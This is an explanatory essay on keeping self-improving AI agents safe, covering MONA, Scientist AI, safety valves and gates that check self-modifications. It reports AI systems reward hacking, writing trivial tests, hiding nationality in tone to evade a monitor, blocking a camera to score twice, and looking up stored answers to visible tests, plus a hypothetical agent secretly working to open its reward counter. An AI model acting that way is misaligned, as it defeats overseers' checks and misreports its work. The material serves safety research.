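In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that did little more than pass them. It earned high rewards but did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward and wrote better programs.

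The second setting involved loan applications. The model had to rewrite an application without mentioning nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers switched the nationalities. The MONA model reached roughly the best score possible without knowing nationality, and switching the nationalities did not change its score.

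The third was a grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then scoring twice. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so a second box makes up for 100 steps, and a game lasts at most 50. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural network, taken from the original study's released data. With ordinary training, the network cheated in 91.5 percent of games and did the intended task in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9 percent.

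That result used perfect approval, calculated from a policy known to behave well. Heath replaced it with approval from a model that had learned to tell intended behaviour from cheating. In the best run the agent still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. That run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the agent had probably not learned enough to cheat or to do the task. We can't tell from this whether learned approval would remain safe with full training.

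If approval depends on results, the agent cheats again. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish each loan decision and used the resulting score as the approval, the agent again hid nationality in its tone, and the frozen model detected it. Overseers therefore have to judge plans by whether they look good in advance, and so lose a good deal of information about what works.

MONA's main loss in usefulness is that the agent may not learn good actions that its overseer fails to recognise as good. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. If the overseer's predictions were perfect, MONA would lose nothing. If they correctly valued each action on the assumption that an expert would take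 over afterwards, the agent would do at least as well as that expert. Real overseers meet neither condition. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because people could still mostly detect and correct those systems' cheating. Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* still presented MONA as an alternative to making overseers better at detecting problems, though their team had shifted much of its effort towards safety work on current models.

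MONA also does not prevent some kinds of cheating. The programming model could read the expected answers in its tests and write code that returns them, which takes only one step. An agent may also find a multi-step trick by luck, or have acquired a long-term goal elsewhere in its training. It still has a reason to make the overseer think well of its current action.

An agent trained this way would upgrade itself only when the overseer approved. This would limit an agent acting for itself, but the limit would be weak in a company that wants more capable models, because the overseer there would approve many upgrades. The agent also does not care how its successor behaves, so it would not decide on its own to build one with a longer horizon, but it would not object if its overseer asked for one.

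### A system without goals

Bengio and colleagues proposed removing the goals altogether. Their Scientist AI would combine a model of the world that generates theories to explain the data with a program that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The factory's owner could ask how likely a new planner is to raise output or to resist being switched off. The system would answer without preferring either outcome, so it would have no reason to improve itself or tamper with anything.

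A predictor can influence events even if nobody intends it to. A forecast that a candidate will win an election may change how people vote, and a system rewarded for accuracy could learn to choose forecasts that make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that answers as though it did not exist, or had no effect on the world it describes. Its training objective would also be independent of what happens when people use its answers. That objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data, so they expect more computing power to make the system both more accurate and safer. Their proposal is a research plan, and these properties have yet to be shown in a system at the scale they intend.

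The obvious objection is that somebody could easily turn such a system into an agent. A short program would be enough:

1. List the actions that the factory could take today.
2. Ask the Scientist AI how many clips there would be in 100 days after each one.
3. Carry out the action with the highest answer, and start again tomorrow.

The predictor wants nothing, but the whole arrangement maximises clips. If the list includes upgrades, it will choose them whenever they pay.

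Bengio and colleagues accept that some people will build agents anyway, because of competitive pressure, carelessness or even a wish to see AI replace humanity. They suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action an agent proposes and blocks the action if that chance is above a limit. This could help a careful company, but nothing obliges a careless one to keep the guardrail. A good predictor would also make that company's agent more capable.

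Much of the usefulness could remain, because Bengio and colleagues expect the system to design experiments as well as explain results. People would have to carry out the experiments or let an agent do so. One intended use is research on building more intelligent AI safely, so a system with no wish to improve itself might still speed up the improvement of its successors.

### A motivator left easy to subvert

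One paradoxical proposal is to leave the agent's motivator unprotected. If an AI that can easily fake its score has no use for more intelligence, it might stop improving itself before it became dangerous. On this view, a moderate amount of safety work could be worse than very little, because it would remove the easy ways to fake the score without making the AI's goals safe.

Menezes made a similar argument using a scale of intelligence that marks human level and a "protection limit", the level at which an AI can defeat the best protection people can build around its scoring rule. A superhuman AI below that limit still pursues the goal its designers wrote, with the dangers of a badly written goal, until it passes the limit, rewrites the rule and becomes inert. Better protection raises the limit, which widens the dangerous range. It also gives the AI more time to start an evolutionary process,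 whose products would compete to survive and would not become inert. Menezes admitted that nobody can estimate how likely this is.

Both arguments depend on the agent going idle once it has a perfect score. If it has something to lose by being stopped, it may defend its fake reward instead. In that case, the valve would release a capable agent with a strong reason to keep people away from its computer.

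Designers could try to build a safety valve, a way for the agent to collect its maximum reward that leaves it with nothing to defend. Suppose the factory agent can earn a reward of at most 1 a day for 100 days, and pressing a certain button raises its total to 100 at once and switches it off for good. No other plan can earn more, so the agent presses the button if it can. If the button is within easy reach, the factory makes no clips. If the designers put it behind a lock, the agent works until it can open the lock, and it has a reason to improve itself so that it can do so sooner. The lock would have to be too hard for a merely useful agent to open, but easier to open than any dangerous alternative would be to carry out. The designers would have to judge this for an agent more capable than any they had tested.

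Doing less safety work would not keep the valve open either, because companies have their own commercial reasons to close such loopholes.

An agent could also defeat the valve by building a second system to keep its reward signal high before it damages itself by tampering. The agent could then become inert while the second system continued to maintain the signal, and people might take the agent's inactivity as proof that the valve had worked.

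## Checking each change an agent makes to itself

A safety valve works only if the agent chooses to use it. Designers can instead leave the agent's wants alone and control which of its changes take effect. Suppose the factory agent can replace its planner only by submitting the new version to a gate, which tests it and then installs or discards it. The designers don't have to know why the agent wants the new planner, but they do have to decide in advance what the gate tests, what the agent can see of those tests, and what keeps running after a rejection. A company can use the same kind of gate when it orders its models to improve one another.

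### Why no automatic gate gets every case right

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other change. Their gate is a program that reads the current agent and a proposed replacement, and always decides whether to accept the replacement. It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement.

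The proof uses a very simple score. An agent scores 1 if, when started on a fixed input, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. If the current agent scores 0, somebody can write a candidate that defeats the gate:

1. The candidate runs a copy of the gate on the current agent and on itself. (A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this.)
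2. If the gate accepts the candidate, the candidate outputs 0. It is no better than the current agent, so the gate has accepted a change that isn't an improvement.
3. If the gate rejects the candidate, the candidate outputs 1. It is a real improvement, and the gate has missed it.

In the factory, this candidate would be a planner that works out the gate's verdict, then leaves the machines idle if the verdict is yes and runs them well if it is no. The proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can determine, for every program, whether it behaves in some particular way.

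The same trick also defeats a gate that only has to find one improvement in a list containing at least one, though this looks easier than judging every candidate. The list can consist of copies of the current agent and one candidate that is worthless if the gate picks it and an improvement if the gate doesn't. The gate fails even if it can read the program that generates the list.

Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help. If a gate tossed coins and was wrong at most a third of the time, another program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists, and an agent can learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, though a person wouldn't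 necessarily judge better.

These are worst-case results about a contrived candidate, and a gate that failed only on such candidates would be excellent. The results also don't rule out a gate that is safe because it is too strict. A gate that rejects every change is sound. A gate that requires a proof, as a Gödel machine does, is sound if its axioms are true, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

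### What strictness costs over many rounds

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, worked out how much progress an agent loses when a strict gate checks its changes. The gate measures some features of each proposed change and accepts the change if it looks safe. Some unsafe changes look like safe ones, so a gate that accepts fewer unsafe changes must also reject more safe ones.

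Suppose the measurements of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves of the same width, with means one standard deviation apart. The designers make the gate so strict that even if every proposal were unsafe, it would accept an average of only one.

| Proposals | Chance of accepting an unsafe change | Chance of accepting a safe change | Changes accepted if every proposal is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
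| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 |

Ten thousand times as many proposals produce less than ten times as many improvements.

This makes it impractical to keep the total risk of losing a goal below 2 percent by starting at 1 percent and halving the risk every round. The gate in this example could meet those limits by growing stricter each round, but it would probably never accept a change. Even if every proposal were safe, it would accept an average of only about 0.24 changes over infinitely many rounds. Scrivens proved that the expected number of accepted changes stays finite for the usual ways of shrinking the risk. That result doesn't hold for some schedules that shrink the risk more slowly, but even with those, the gate accepts very few changes over any realistic number of rounds.

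A gate that accepts only changes proven safe can avoid the problem. Suppose the agent's behaviour can shift by at most L for each unit of change in its parameters, and the current behaviour is a distance m from the nearest unsafe behaviour. Any change smaller than m/L is then safe. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, such a gate accepted 35 percent of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones, provided that the estimate of L was correct. But the gate approves only small steps from settings already known to be safe, and it requires a definition of "unsafe" precise enough to measure distance from.

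### Limited tests and hidden losses

Real gates usually test a limited number of candidates, each for a limited time. Moser and colleagues showed that these limits make it possible again for a gate to be perfect, as judged by the score in the limited test. The gate runs each candidate up to the time limit and picks one that scores higher than the current agent. The self-referring candidate no longer works because it would have to run the gate, which takes longer than the time allowed for one candidate, so it runs out of time and scores 0.

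But the limited score can rise while real performance falls. Suppose the factory's gate gives each planner ten orders and counts those it fills within an hour. The original planner fills all ten correctly but takes longer than an hour over each. Each accepted update makes one order fast enough to count and causes another to fail completely:

| Accepted updates | Orders filled within an hour (measured score) | Orders filled late | Orders never filled | Orders filled in total (true score) |
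|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each of the gate's decisions is correct by its own standard, yet the factory loses half its orders. This happens even though nobody is trying to fool the gate and no candidate refers to itself. With 2k orders, the measured score can rise from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k.

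A longer test would expose the loss at once, so Moser and colleagues recommend quick tests in each round and an occasional longer one. They leave open how fast the losses could grow if the agent adapted to the schedule of long tests.

### An agent graded on hidden data

The company Weco AI has tried to build a gate that is hard to exploit. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, AIDE², which has two loops.

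In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to improve. It edits the code until it has used up a fixed budget, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version. The gate runs the rewritten agent on three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for contest-style puzzles, and improving the code that turns language models into agents. It grades the submitted solutions on data that the research agent never sees. A rewrite replaces the current version only if its average grade is the highest so far.

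A rewrite gains no advantage by making the agent better at exploiting the scores it can see, because the data are private, or by using more resources, because the budget is fixed.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and the gate accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The main run's final agent also matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks, so the gains did not come only from fitting the gate's own tasks. One of these benchmarks was a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything the gate had tested, and the final agent improved the forecasts about twice as much as the staff's agent did.

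The private grade made a difference, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received one had beaten the current version on the visible score. But grades vary by chance, and Srikanth and colleagues warn that one lucky grade could lead to a worse agent replacing the current one and send later rounds in the wrong direction.

The rewrites could change how the research agent searched for solutions, what it remembered, how it checked its work and which solution it submitted, but not the language models, the budgets or the rule for accepting rewrites. The human-engineered agent stayed in the outer loop throughout the main run, so the improved agents did not write their own successors. In a separate test, an improved agent took over the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps. The average final grade was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when the human-engineered agent was in that role. The grades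 are too close to show whether improved agents are better at making further improvements, which runaway improvement would require.

The agent was also not fully separated from the gate. One task's scoring script failed on every test case if any single case failed, and one accepted rewrite included a patch that fixed this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system could have exploited the fault instead, and an agent that can repair its own scoring may also be able to corrupt it.

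### A side effect nobody asked for

The rewrites also seem to have reduced reward hacking. To measure this, Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips, a kind of task that the gate had never used. Each agent saw only how fast its program ran in isolation. The researchers then used the program to train a real model. They counted a program as a hack if it had appeared more than 2 percent faster in isolation but then crashed or lost more than half of that speedup in real use.

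The rate fell from 55 percent for the original agent to 39 percent after five accepted rewrites and 32 percent after all seven. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39 percent. There were only 38 test cases, so the whole improvement is about nine cases. The definition also counts honest work that didn't carry over, so the rate doesn't measure how often an agent cheated deliberately.

The study doesn't identify which rewrites caused the fall. One plausible cause is a new standing instruction that reminds the model that hidden data will decide its score and tells it to prefer solutions that hold up generally. Another rewrite added a penalty for suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed the outside tests, they found that the penalty had never changed which solution the agent chose. If the standing instruction caused the fall, the agent may have learned only that somebody would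 check its work.

### When agents can see the tests

An earlier system shows that a self-improving agent can also learn to beat its test. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built coding agents that edit their own code. The system keeps an archive of agents, picks one to modify, tests the modified agent on programming tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. The agents could not change the underlying language model or the rules for running the archive.

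In a separate experiment, the researchers used the system to reduce a specific fault in the agents' behaviour. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, even though the researchers had hidden the code that checked for the fault. They found that such hacking was more common when the code was visible.

This gate was more lenient than the one in AIDE², since a new agent did not have to score higher than its parent. This helped because the best agent descended from two versions that scored worse than their parents, and a gate that required improvement would have rejected them.

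Tests that agents can see become less informative as programs get longer. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same company as AIDE², gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores in the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program length.

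In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. An early attempt was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. A later attempt looked up stored answers to the visible tests, and passed 97 percent of them and none of the hidden tests. The search kept the later attempt because it selected attempts by their scores on the visible tests.

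Deliberate tricks like this were rare. Usually each feature worked by itself but not with the others. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but all had some gap. Showing the agents more realistic tests cut the gap for a database from 35 points to 9 but increased it by 25 points for the compiler. Zhao and colleagues studied agents that write other programs rather than modify themselves, but a gate for self-improvement that relies on visible tests has the same weakness.

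A gate that doesn't measure performance gives agents no score to exploit. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, tried one that checks only whether the new code is valid and runs properly. In each round, a language model writes seven modified versions of the agent, reads their code, and combines the changes that seem compatible. The agent's success rate on a set of software problems rose from 60.0 to 85.6 percent, nearly as high as the 86.7 percent that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached by repeatedly testing its agents on those problems. On a second benchmark, which neither system had used, the agent scored 73.3 percent, compared with 63.3 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

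Without these basic checks, the final success rate was 59.4 percent, slightly below the starting rate. But in the run that Ren and colleagues examined closely, two of the five accepted updates made the agent worse, which the checks could not detect.

### Failures that continue after somebody finds them

A change can also pass every test and become unsafe later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied programs that check whether an agent has permission to act. The original program checks before every action. A language model then edits it to use less computation, for example by remembering the answer and checking again only when the local permission record changes. The edited program passes all the tests. Later, the service starts to make one user's permission depend on another's, so a user can lose permission without any change to the local record.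 The edited program then lets the agent keep acting without permission, while the original still works correctly.

The researchers then gave every system new tests that exposed the fault. Systems that chose programs by their old scores kept running unsafe ones in 22 of 48 histories, although each of the 22 archives contained a correct program. Updating the scores fixed all 22 on the main tests. Three of the 48 selected programs were still unsafe on a separate set of tests that combined events in new ways, so updated scores can miss faults that the tests behind them don't cover.

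A second problem arises when the current program and all its proposed replacements fail the tests. Many systems then keep running the current program, despite its known fault, because no replacement has beaten it. In each of 14 such cases, keeping the current program left the system unsafe, while returning to the original made it safe. The original must still pass the current tests. If no available program passes them, the only safe choice is to stop until somebody produces one that does.

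Which program the model edits next also matters. Starting from 42 failed programs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had language models repair either the failed version or the original. After six rounds, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the original. The advantage of editing the original varied between models, and stronger models repaired most of the failed versions anyway.

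Some of the efficiency gains remained with safety checks in place. Systems that ran the full tests every round, or went back to an older program that still passed, ended with correct programs that needed over 43 percent fewer resources to run. This figure excludes the resources used for testing, which could exceed the savings for a program that runs only briefly. The study assumes that the original program is correct and that the tests give correct results for whatever they cover. These conditions are much easier to meet for permissions than for an agent's goals.

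A gate that checks code may also miss changes made outside the code. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that Shao and colleagues found self-modification can make agents less safe through their parameters, memories, tools and working procedures. For example, an agent can accumulate experiences that encourage unsafe behaviour and override its original limits. *SEABench* (2026) tests for problems that arise this way in ordinary use, without an attacker. If the factory agent learns from its managers' praise that skipping safety checks is welcome, that change never goes through the gate.

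### How capable were the agents in these tests?

The evidence for these choices comes from systems of quite different kinds:

| Choice made at the start | Evidence | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Grade on data the agent can't see | Good: gains carried over to other tasks in AIDE², though an agent still beat a hidden check in the Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding and research agents that rewrite the code around a fixed language model |
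| Retest whatever is running, and replace it if it fails | Good, if the tests cover the fault | Small permission-checking programs that language models edit |
| Accept only changes with a proof of safety | Sound in theory, with one small trial | Minor changes to GPT-2 |
| Run longer tests from time to time | A proof that short tests can hide losses, but no experiment | – |
| Have people review each change | Outside the theorems, and not compared with automatic gates in these experiments | – |

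Human review may get harder as the changes add up. Srikanth and colleagues found the agents AIDE² produced hard to interpret. They couldn't tell which parts of the code improved performance and which were useless leftovers.

The self-improving agents in these experiments also kept the same language model throughout. The rewrites could change how an agent pursued any goals the model had acquired in training, but they could not retrain the model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest letting future agents rewrite their own training as well. If they did, a gate would have to check whether the motivator had changed, which a performance score can't show.

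The factory agent that secretly plans to open its counter would pass such a gate, because until it can open the counter it wants the same upgrades as an agent that cares about clips. A gate that grades upgrades by output on hidden orders would approve all four that the agent needs to open the counter, since each one does improve output.
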